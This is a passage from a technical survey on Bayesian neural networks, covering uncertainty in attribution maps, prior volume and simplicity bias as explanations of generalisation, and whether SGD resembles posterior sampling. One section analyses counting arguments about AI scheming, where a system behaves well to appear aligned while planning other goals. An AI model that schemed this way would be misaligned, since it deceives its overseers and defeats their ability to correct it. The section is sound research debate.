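Many attribution methods depend only on the function the network computes. Occlusion, for example, masks part of the input and measures how much the output changes. In the two-weight network, the settings (1, 2) and (4, ½) both compute y = 2x, so their occlusion and gradient maps are identical. Permuting, rescaling or splitting neurons therefore adds nothing to the spread of the maps, and a sampler can ignore all but one copy of each solution. For the same reason, these maps cannot distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function, such as the clock algorithm and the lookup table for modular addition.

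Bykov and colleagues also allow methods that use the weights directly, and some of these lose the invariance. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output's value back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to the contributions of the neurons below. The version in the digit experiment, LRP-ε, adds a small constant ε to the denominator of each proportion. With ε = 0.1 and x = 1, the input's relevance in the two-weight network is

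$$2 \cdot \frac{2}{2.1} \cdot \frac{2}{2.1} \approx 1.81 \quad \text{at } (1, 2), \qquad 2 \cdot \frac{2}{2.1} \cdot \frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 1.59 \quad \text{at } (4, \tfrac12).$$

The function is identical, so the difference comes only from the scale of the hidden neuron. It disappears as ε approaches zero.

Comparing explanations of hidden neurons across samples requires matching the neurons first, with all the difficulties of alignment. Output neurons don't need matching, because the labels fix which class each output represents.

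### What different samples look for

Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, used feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. They chose the output neuron for a class, so they could compare which image features activate it in different posterior samples without matching hidden neurons.

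In one experiment, Grinwald and colleagues used dropout to sample ten networks from a classifier of places and visualised the class "farm" for each. Some images showed barns and tractors, others sheep or cows. Four networks recognised a particular photograph of a farm with no animals in it. The six that failed mostly had animals in their visualisations. After the researchers pasted a small sheep into the photograph, all ten classified it correctly.

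This intervention is better evidence than the visualisations alone, because they suggested a change that then had the expected effect. It is still a weak test. Adding a sheep might make "farm" more likely for any network, and the four networks that were already right could not improve in accuracy. A stronger test would compare how much the sheep raised each network's score for "farm".

To measure diversity, Grinwald and colleagues trained a second network to place similar visualisations close together, then calculated the variance of their positions. Repeated visualisations of the same network lay much closer together than those of different networks, so the random starting image mattered little. Across 100 sets of 100 sampled networks, this variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the average uncertainty of the predictions. Stronger random changes to the weights could increase both the variance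 and the uncertainty, so the correlation does not show that different features caused the uncertainty.

Of the approximations compared, a form of Laplace approximation gave the least diverse visualisations. MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each of ten separately trained networks, came next, and dropout gave the most diverse, even when it switched off only 5% of neurons. This is surprising because dropout samples versions of one network, which might be expected to differ less than ten training runs. Diversity rose further at dropout rates of 10% and 25%, while accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.7%. The analyst chooses the dropout rate and so influences how uncertain the explanation appears. The ranking is also weakened because Grinwald and colleagues trained a separate distance measure for each approximation.

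Grinwald and colleagues also varied the width of an image classifier from one fifth to ten times its usual value. As width increased, the ten MultiSWAG solutions became more alike, but the samples around each one became more varied. The first trend is consistent with theory about very wide networks, in which separate training runs lead to similar functions. They knew of no explanation for the second trend.

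### Concepts that mean-field networks tend to miss

A method of approximation can also affect which patterns the sampled networks contain. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, studied this for mean-field variational inference. For them a concept is a set of inputs that affect the output only when all of them are present, such as the eyes, nose and mouth of a face. The strength of a concept S is

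$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(x_T),$$

where v(x_T) is the output when only the inputs in T are visible. Suppose the output is 0 with both of two inputs hidden, 1 with either one visible and 5 with both visible. The strength of the pair is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, the part of the output that neither input produces alone.

Their argument begins by replacing noise in the weights with noise in the inputs and early layers, which reproduced the networks' internal responses well in experiments. In the simplest case, noise of standard deviation σ gives a concept's strength the variance

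$$\operatorname{Var}[I(S)] = U^2\left[\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{|S|} - 1\right].$$

Here U is the strength without noise and τ is how far masking moves an input. For σ/τ = 0.2, the variance is 0.04U² for a concept with one input and 1.19U² for a concept with twenty. Ren and colleagues then treat learning as a regression on the concepts. The best coefficient for each concept is proportional to its activation's mean divided by the variance, so concepts with many inputs receive less weight. This step assumes that concepts vary independently, which is doubtful when they share inputs.

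In experiments on image and tabular data, concepts that combine many inputs were weaker in mean-field networks than in ordinary ones, including in pairs trained to the same accuracy. The effect appeared even when Ren and colleagues took a trained ordinary network and added variance to its weights. Since that network had learned without noise, some of the weakening must come from averaging over noisy weights rather than from training. The experiments did not cover dropout, and they are weak evidence about the exact posterior, which can include correlations that mean-field inference rules out. An analyst who samples from a mean-field approximation may therefore find simple explanations partly because the approximation weakens complex ones.

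### The probability that an input is used

More recent work builds the explanation into the model. Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, give every weight an on-off switch. The prior sets a weight to exactly zero when its switch is off and gives it a Gaussian distribution when the switch is on. The final network keeps only the weights whose switches have a posterior probability above 0.5 of being on. Inputs can connect directly to any layer, so the network can represent a linear relation without hidden neurons.

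An input can affect the output only if a chain of active weights, called an active path, connects the two. For data from y = x₁ + x₂ with two irrelevant inputs, x₃ and x₄, active paths remained only for x₁ and x₂. On handwritten digits, a network with 935 active weights reached 97% accuracy. Permuting the hidden neurons doesn't change which inputs have active paths, so checking for these paths avoids the main problem with interpreting single weights.

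The probabilities of individual switches do not avoid this problem. If a task needs one hidden neuron and the network has ten interchangeable ones, each is the active neuron with probability 1/10 in the exact posterior. The switch probability of every weight in these neurons is then below the 0.5 threshold, so the final network loses them all. The method can work because its variational approximation can settle on one arrangement of neurons, which means the sparse network is partly a product of the approximation.

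The threshold can mislead. For example, a path of two weights, each active with probability 0.7, passes the threshold at both steps, but if the switches are independent, the whole path exists in only 49% of samples. The threshold can also exclude too much. If three inputs carry the same information and the network needs only one of them, each may have a probability of 1/3, so the threshold would exclude all three. A better estimate of the probability that an input matters is the fraction of samples, each drawn as a whole set of switches, in which the input has an active path.

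Høyheim and colleagues also explain individual predictions. A ReLU network is linear near almost every input, so its gradient gives exact local coefficients. Sampling the weights then gives an interval for each coefficient. But they hold the switches fixed while sampling, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about which paths exist.

### Uncertainty about the network and error in the method

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, applied the approach to a network that recognises faults in electrical signals. Three sampled networks correctly identified a signal with both flicker and a drop in voltage, but their occlusion maps differed on which of the two had determined the answer. For another signal, 500 maps fell into five clusters. All the sampled networks classified that signal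 correctly, although some of their maps gave most relevance to parts outside the fault.

They also separate two kinds of error in a summary of the maps. For the average score at one time point, which lies between −1 and 1, their result implies that with 95% probability

$$\text{error} \le W_1(P, Q) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2K}},$$

where K is the number of samples and W₁ measures the distance between the score's exact distribution P and its approximate distribution Q. The second term is about 0.27 for 100 samples and 0.14 for 400. The first stays the same however many samples one draws, and nobody can calculate it without the exact posterior.

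This makes the approximation the most serious problem for the approach. Chen and colleagues report a "90% band" for each score, but this only guarantees that a new draw from the same approximation will fall inside the band about 90% of the time. They also adjust the width of the approximate posterior until its predictions have the right confidence. That is a sensible check on predictions, but it doesn't ensure that the explanations vary by the right amount, as the example with correlated inputs shows. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts any approximation that defines a probability distribution over weights, so it is only as reliable as the approximation an analyst supplies. Agreement between several approximations would be some reassurance, but comparing them with a sampler known to represent the posterior well would be a stronger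 check.

Even exact posterior samples cannot correct a poor explanation method. For instance, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although returning x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. If every sampled network computed this function, every gradient map would wrongly give x zero relevance at x = 2. Tests on the network itself can expose such errors, for example by deleting the features with the highest scores and measuring how quickly the prediction fails.

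Some methods attach intervals to explanations without accounting for uncertainty about the network's weights. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) compares Bayesian versions of LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. The network stays fixed, and the intervals narrow as the analyst tests more copies. A narrow interval means that the simple model's coefficients are estimated precisely, but it doesn't show whether other networks that fit the training data would have the same explanation.

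## Whether the prior explains why networks generalise

A network that can fit its training data can usually do so in many ways, most of which are useless on new inputs. For example, if a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of 128 possible inputs, and the training set contains the answers for 64 of them, then 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the training set perfectly and differ only on the other 64 inputs. A function picked at random from these would do no better on those inputs than a coin toss. Trained networks often do much better, even when they have far more weights than training examples.

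Counting parameters doesn't explain why networks generalise. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. The paper conjectured that the usual Bayesian comparison of models may fail here because it ignores how quickly the volume of usable weight settings grows with width.

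The volume argument builds on that idea. Weights drawn at random compute some functions far more often than others, and the frequent functions tend to be simple. Among functions that fit the data equally well, the posterior keeps the prior's proportions, so it favours the simple ones. Real data mostly have simple regularities too, so these functions tend to predict new examples correctly. The argument applies to ordinary training only if gradient descent reaches each function about as often as sampling from the posterior would. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tests this by training between 10,000 and a million networks and counting how often they compute each function.

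### How one function gets more of the prior than another

The prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is the total prior mass of the weight settings that compute it. If outputs are real numbers, each individual function usually has probability zero, so researchers compare only the class labels that networks give to a finite set of inputs.

A network with very few possible weights lets us do the sum by hand. Let

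$$f(x) = v_1 \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 x) + v_2 \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 x),$$

and let each of the four weights be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. That makes 81 equally likely settings, which are very unevenly divided among the functions:

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 29 |
| ReLU(x) | 10 |
| The absolute value of x | 2 |
| 2 ReLU(x) | 1 |

ReLU(x) needs only one neuron, and either of the two can compute it. The other neuron contributes nothing in five of its nine settings, so 2 × 5 = 10 settings of the network compute ReLU(x). The absolute value is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which needs both neurons, so only 2 settings compute it, one for each order of the neurons. Swapping the neurons doubles both counts, so the difference between 10 and 2 comes entirely from the idle neuron. With continuous weights, a weight that has no effect can similarly take any value, while one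 that affects the output has to stay within limits.

If the training data consist of one example, f(1) = 1, only ReLU(x), the absolute value and the straight line f(x) = x fit it, with 10, 2 and 2 settings respectively. The posterior therefore gives ReLU(x), and so the prediction f(−1) = 0, a probability of 10/14, or 71%. This looks like good generalisation from a single example if the data came from ReLU(x), but if they came from the absolute value, the same posterior gives 86% probability to wrong values at x = −1.

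The straight line also shows that "simple" depends on the architecture. Most people would call y = x simpler than ReLU(x), but this network needs twice as many neurons to represent it.

### Why frequent functions should be simple

Kolmogorov complexity is a definition of simplicity that partly avoids such judgments. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints its full list of outputs. Suppose a function has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Because probabilities sum to 1, at most 2²⁰ functions can be at least that probable. A program containing a description of the architecture and the prior could list them all, and 20 more bits would identify the function in that list. The function's complexity is therefore at most about 20 bits plus the length of the description.

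Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use a bound of this kind,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f) + b},$$

where K is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound works in one direction only. A frequent function must be simple, but a simple function may still be rare. Nor does the bound show that any function is frequent, since a prior that treated all functions alike would satisfy it as well. In small examples, b may also be large compared with the few bits needed to write out a function in full. Whether networks really have a strong bias is a question for experiments.

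### Counting functions in random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. It has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, nearly all of which it can express. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The function in r-th place had a probability close to

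$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

so the most common function appeared in about 1% of the networks, and the thousandth in about 0.001%. An even spread would have given each function a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Gaussian and uniform distributions over the weights, with several variances, gave almost the same curve.

They estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples can cover only the first ten or so, and the rest is extrapolated from the formula. If the formula holds throughout, almost 80% of the prior mass belongs to functions that would each appear less than once, on average, in ten billion samples.

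The common functions were all simple by a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns in the list of 128 outputs. Several other measures also correlated with probability, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and how often its output changes when one input changes. These measures do not always agree. The parity function, which returns 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, can be described in one sentence, but changing any input changes its output, so no function is more complex by the last measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that it remains open which measure best captures the regularity of real-world data. This weakens the step from "networks prefer simple functions" to "networks generalise", because the step requires the functions that networks prefer and the patterns in real data to be simple in the same sense.

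For image classifiers nobody can count functions one by one. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead estimated P(U), the prior probability that a random network gives the right label to every one of m training examples. A theorem from learning theory then limits the expected error ε on new examples for functions drawn from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

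$$-\ln(1 - \epsilon) \le \frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln \frac{2m}{\delta}}{m - 1}.$$

The limit on the error falls as P(U), the share of the prior that agrees with the training labels, rises. The experiments used 10,000 training images from each dataset, with the classes divided into two groups, and approximated P(U) with a Gaussian process. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the limit was 13.4% and the measured error 2.3%. A limit of 13.4% implies a P(U) of about 10⁻⁶²⁰, which is tiny but far larger than the probability that coin tosses would match all 10,000 labels, about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰.

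On the photographs of CIFAR-10, the limit on the error was 48.5%, barely below the 50% expected from guessing, and the actual error was 32.0%. The limits did rank the datasets in the right order, and as the researchers randomised more of the labels, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude while the error rose. The error in the theorem is an average over functions drawn from the posterior, so a low value means that few of those functions make many mistakes. It does not show which of them a particular trained network computes, or by what mechanism.

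### Weakening the bias on purpose

Networks whose prior favours simple functions generalise well, but another property might be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the prior. They kept the seven binary inputs but used tanh networks with ten layers, each 40 neurons wide, and varied the scale of the random initial weights from 1 to 8. The bias towards simple functions resembled that of ReLU networks at scale 1 and was weaker at scale 8. Changing the scale has little effect on ReLU networks, so the result depends on the combination of activation function and weight scale.

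They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the rest. The scale-8 networks did much worse than the scale-1 networks on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones. The functions they learned also differed in the expected direction, with the scale-1 networks most often finding one simpler than the target and the scale-8 networks usually finding more complex ones. So even a helpful prior leads to mistakes, which tend to be oversimplifications.

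Mingard and colleagues estimate that the scale-8 prior makes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this is still too little to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Roughly 2ᴷ functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity gets the same total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), a function of complexity 120 is 2⁸⁰ times less probable than one of complexity 20, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many of them, so together they get about a million times as much of the prior probability.

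At scale 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. Each simple function is more probable than each complex one, but complex functions as a group are not rare, so it is misleading to say that random networks usually compute simple functions.

A rough calculation shows why a flat total can be enough. Suppose 100 levels of complexity share the prior equally and the target has complexity 40, so its prior probability is about 2⁻⁴⁰/100. A function unrelated to the target matches 64 training labels by chance with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so all such functions together keep at most about 2⁻⁶⁴ of the prior. After training, the target outweighs them by about 170,000 to 1. If the target has complexity 80, they outweigh it instead. Lempel–Ziv complexity is not exactly a number of bits, so the figures are only illustrative, but they are consistent with the failure of both networks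 on complex targets.

Mingard and colleagues made a quantitative prediction along similar lines. They multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by the chance that its most accurate functions would fit m training examples:

$$P(K \mid D) \propto P(K)\, \big\langle (1 - \epsilon)^m \big\rangle.$$

Here ε is the fraction of inputs that a function gets wrong, and the average covers the five functions with the fewest errors at that level. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 independently drawn examples. The prediction captured the main trends in the complexity of gradient-trained networks for three targets and several training set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of five changed little. The agreement is good evidence for the volume argument, because the prior came from untrained networks and the prediction was about trained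 ones. However, the prediction covers only the complexity of the learned function, and many functions share each level of complexity.

The image experiments are less conclusive. Tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs generalised worse with a larger weight scale or more layers, and the larger scale also shifted the prior towards complex functions. The datasets were too large for the researchers to calculate the likelihoods. A larger weight scale also changes how gradients behave during training, so worse accuracy alone doesn't show that the prior is the cause.

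Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They treat why one good network outperforms another as a separate question, and they suspect that much of the progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser introduces.

### Fitting networks by guessing

If volume matters more than the training method, networks fitted by other methods should generalise too. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) gave an early hint that they do. It reports training the image network VGG13 with eleven gradient methods and two that used no gradients. The networks trained by all thirteen methods generalised far better than a linear model.

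In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) replaced gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws every weight at random from between −1 and 1 and starts again if the network misclassifies any training example. They used it to fit LeNet, which has over 10,000 weights, to between 2 and 32 examples from two classes of digits or photographs. The same network could also fit the training examples perfectly while misclassifying 10,000 test images. Yet the guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by gradient descent, and wider guessed networks were more accurate.

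Chiang and colleagues made this comparison between networks with similar training loss. They first rescaled the weights in each layer, because a network that already classifies every example correctly can otherwise reduce its loss just by making its weights larger. Matching the loss is a fair test of the volume argument, because that argument concerns functions that fit equally well. But most guessed networks fit the examples only narrowly and have a high loss, and Chiang and colleagues say that gradient descent would look much better without the matching. Some of the success of ordinary training therefore comes from reaching a low loss.

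Guessing weights also quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. If the prior made all labellings equally likely, a random network would match 32 binary labels about once in four billion attempts. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues switched to searches that change weights step by step without gradients. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, but the researchers acknowledge that such searches do not directly test the volume hypothesis.

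More recent evidence is mixed. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman (2026) examined an apparent conflict between two groups of experiments that used training sets of different sizes. In one, networks sampled at random until the training error reached zero generalised poorly; in the other, as Pakman describes it, estimates based on molecular dynamics supported the hypothesis. To cover the sizes in between, he used binary networks, whose weights take only two values, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings. His sampler moves away from accuracy levels it has already visited often, which lets it estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, including combinations that guessing would never find. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

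That supports the volume argument when data is plentiful, which is where the argument matters most. It is harder to reconcile with the near-equality that Chiang and colleagues found with at most 32 examples, though the difference may arise because they matched the loss.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a standard theoretical model in which a network represents a matrix as a product of weight matrices, guess and check generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. The paper describes this as the first canonical case in which guess and check is provably inferior to gradient descent. With two factors, width could do harm because each entry of the product is a sum with one term per hidden neuron. With many neurons and suitable scaling, the entries behave almost like independent Gaussians, so the known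 entries carry almost no information about the missing ones. LeNet improved with width under the same procedure, so a result about volume in one architecture may not hold in another.

### Estimating the volume around one trained network

Large networks need a method that doesn't wait for random weights to land in the right place. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and ask how much of the prior surrounds it. They take the distribution from which training draws its initial weights as the prior. From the trained weights they move in a straight line in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a fixed amount, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. After many directions, they combine the distances into a volume. (The local learning coefficient describes how fast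 a volume of this sort shrinks as the threshold falls, whereas here the volume itself is the aim.)

In high dimensions, typical directions give a volume estimate that is far too small. If an ellipsoid has 1,000 axes, half of length 1 and half of length 100, its volume is the same as if every axis had length 10. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.4. A typical direction therefore gives a volume about 850 orders of magnitude too small. The correct average depends on extremely rare directions that a sample will almost certainly miss. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions in which the loss seems flat, judging by the optimiser's records. This raised their estimates considerably, and since a large overestimate is very unlikely with this method, they treat higher values as more accurate.

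Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, a small language model, or about 39 bits for each of its 31 million weights. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits, and rounding at that precision hardly affects what a network does. Either the estimate is still much too low, or many trained weights lie far outside the range that the initial distribution makes likely. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

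Even an exact value would be only part of P(f), because the method covers only weight settings that a straight line can reach from the trained network. It leaves out reordered copies of the network and most of any curved set of equivalent settings, such as the hyperbola of the two-weight network. The method also treats networks as behaving the same if they make similar predictions on a sample, which for Pythia was 20 passages of text.

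Comparisons between networks may still be valid despite these errors if the errors are similar for both networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and trained the other, which they call poisoned, to fit the training data but do badly on a separate set of images. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the volume argument predicts. The difference was visible even on training images, where the two behaved alike. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume until about 30,000 steps into training, when it began to overfit. Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis but say that no specific version of it has been confirmed or refuted.

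### Counting arguments about scheming

Similar reasoning appears in forecasts about whether advanced AI systems will scheme, which means behaving well to appear aligned with human interests while planning to pursue other goals later. One argument in Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming is that a great many different goals would give a system a strategic reason to behave well in training, whereas only a narrow set would make it behave well for the intended reasons. If most networks that perform well would be schemers, training seems likely to produce one. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict count of this kind from the weaker, "hazy" claim that scheming deserves substantial weight because there are so many routes to it, unless there is a reason to expect otherwise.

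Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed. The 2⁶⁴ functions at the start of this section are an example. A count gives a probability only if every item counted is equally likely, and the Boolean and guessing experiments both show that functions are far from equally likely.

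There is also no fixed way to count goals. "Help the user" can count as one goal or as a thousand variants, and the odds depend on which count is used. The strict version therefore needs a uniform distribution over some list of goals, and nobody has justified one.

The hazy version of the counting argument is harder to dismiss. In the general form that *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out, the larger class is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the smaller one. For overfitting, the prior over functions provides such a reason. Critics of Belrose and Pope replied that people learned to avoid overfitting by trial and error, and have not yet had that opportunity with scheming. The history only partly supports this reply. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite experiments in which networks generalised without dropout, weight decay or other explicit remedies. But the architecture and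 the scale of the initial weights are also choices, and the scale-8 networks show that a poor choice can cause overfitting.

The analogy is also imperfect because an overfitted network fails on new examples of the same kind as its training data, while a successful schemer would do well on them as part of its strategy. Evidence that the prior favours functions with low test error therefore doesn't distinguish a schemer from a network with the intended goal. For example, if an agent learns a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end, finding the coin and running right earn the same reward in every level of this kind, including new ones. A bias towards simple functions could easily favour running right.

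Both sides need the prior mass of the networks on each side, restricted to those that perform well in training. Suppose there are M scheming goals, and the networks with any one of them have 2⁻ᵏ times the prior mass of all the non-scheming networks. If they all fit the training data equally well, the posterior odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{scheming} \mid D)}{P(\text{not scheming} \mid D)} = M \cdot 2^{-k}.$$

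With k = 20, a thousand goals give odds of about 1 to 1,000, a million give roughly even odds, and a billion give about 1,000 to 1. The counting argument relies on a large M and the appeal to simplicity on a large k, but neither is enough alone because the odds depend on both. In the scale-1 Boolean networks, the same two factors, number and rarity, almost exactly cancelled.

None of the experiments above estimates M or k for scheming. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will one day help to detect scheming, but they report none for a scheming network. The nearest comparison is their poisoned network, which had hidden bad behaviour and a smaller volume. But it had to learn errors on particular images, which probably takes much more information than learning a coherent ulterior goal. We also can't estimate from one poisoned network how many other ways of behaving badly there are,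 or their combined volume.

The choice of prior is a problem for both sides. The Boolean experiments measure functions computed by random initial weights, but a language model fine-tuned for a task starts from weights that already encode a great deal about text and people. A goal that would be very rare among random networks may need only a small change to those weights. Anyone estimating k would have to state which starting distribution they assume and define scheming precisely enough to decide whether a given weight setting counts.

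## Whether a trained network is a typical draw from the posterior

Arguments about prior volume explain a trained network only if training selects networks roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Otherwise, the posterior describes what random sampling would find, and the success of gradient descent needs another explanation.

A localised posterior can instead be used to probe one finished network. This works however training reached the network's weights, but it can't explain why training produced this network instead of another that fits equally well. Explaining that depends heavily on whether training resembles sampling.

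A network can also be typical in its function but not in its weights. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x, gradient descent with very small steps never changes w₁² − w₂², because each weight moves in proportion to the other. Suppose the data fix the slope at 1 and both weights start from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. For one weight to end up twice the size of the other, w₁² − w₂² must be ±1.5, so one of them would have to start more than 12 standard deviations from zero. Yet with a prior variance of 1, one weight is at least twice the size of the other in about 44% of the posterior.

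### When gradient noise imitates a sampler

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, so its steps are noisy. With a constant learning rate, the weights move towards an optimum and then bounce around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that one can tune the long-run distribution of the weights to approximate a posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like a Langevin sampler if its gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and did not change as the weights moved.

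A quadratic loss shows why the noise has to be equal. Let the loss have curvature h_j in direction j, let the gradient noise there have variance c_j, and let ε be the learning rate. With a flat prior and a small ε, the variances are

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{SGD}}(w_j) \approx \frac{\epsilon\, c_j}{2 h_j}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\text{posterior}}(w_j) = \frac{1}{n h_j}.$$

One learning rate can make the SGD and posterior variances equal in every direction only if c_j is the same in all of them. But gradient noise tends to be stronger in directions where the loss is more sharply curved. If c_j is proportional to h_j, SGD spreads equally far in every direction, while the posterior spreads further in flatter ones. For curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the posterior variance is 100 times larger in the flatter direction.

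This calculation covers only the region around one optimum. A posterior sampler would also visit each minimum in proportion to its evidence, here the posterior mass around it. SGD starts from random weights and runs for a limited time, so it may not reach minima in the same proportions, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Counting the functions that training finds

The most direct test is in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. Its main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, trained on 10,000 images to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Two networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. The researchers trained a million networks with SGD, stopping each one as soon as it classified every training image correctly. For comparison, they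 drew a million samples from the posterior of the corresponding infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process.

The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average function that fits the training data has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. Functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two probabilities also correlated for other optimisers, for convolutional networks that classified pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent network that classified film reviews.

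The number 10³⁰ makes the agreement seem more remarkable than it is. The researchers also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent under both methods, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of 100 numbers, one for each image. If a method misclassifies one digit in 20% of cases and another in 10%, it gets both wrong in about 2%. Two methods that misclassify the same few digits at similar rates will therefore give similar probabilities to all the common functions. The agreement is still good evidence that SGD and Bayesian sampling make similar predictions, but not that they produce similar hidden layers, because an infinitely wide network of this kind has no learned features to compare.

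To explain the correlation, the researchers distinguish the volume of weights that compute a function from the set of starting points from which training reaches it. They propose that if the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, functions with larger volumes should usually be easier to reach. The correlation should then weaken when posterior probabilities differ less between functions. To test this, they randomised 20% of the training labels. The average test error rose to 13.4% for SGD but only to 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods still held 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the SGD probability. SGD therefore found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, along with many whose posterior probability was low.

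Even with correct labels, the posterior cannot account for the effects of training settings such as batch size and learning rate, because it does not depend on them. In one set of runs with the Adam optimiser, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size increased from 32 to 512 images. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error for the largest batches to 2.14%.

### Where training does better than a random draw

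Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks. They use Chiang and colleagues' guess and check method instead, which draws random weights until every training example is correct. Each accepted network is an exact draw from a posterior whose likelihood is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise, so the comparison needs no approximation. However, it is limited to at most 32 training images.

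Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessed and trained networks have similar accuracy. Peleg and Hein traced this to the starting weights for SGD, which came from the same wide range as the guesses. Weights of that size produce large differences between the scores of the two classes. With cross-entropy loss, an example whose correct class scores 10 higher than the other has a loss of about 0.00005 and an equally small gradient, so training almost stops once every example is correct. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because rescaling a ReLU layer leaves the predicted class unchanged.

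They fitted 2,000 LeNet-type networks to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD was 83.6% accurate on new images and guessing 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same. Running SGD from the guessed networks also improved almost all of them, even though they already fitted every training example. These trained networks are therefore far from typical draws. One reason is that SGD keeps moving the decision boundary away from the training examples, which does not increase the all-or-nothing likelihood. It would increase a cross-entropy likelihood somewhat, so the experiment doesn't rule out a closer match with a posterior based on cross-entropy.

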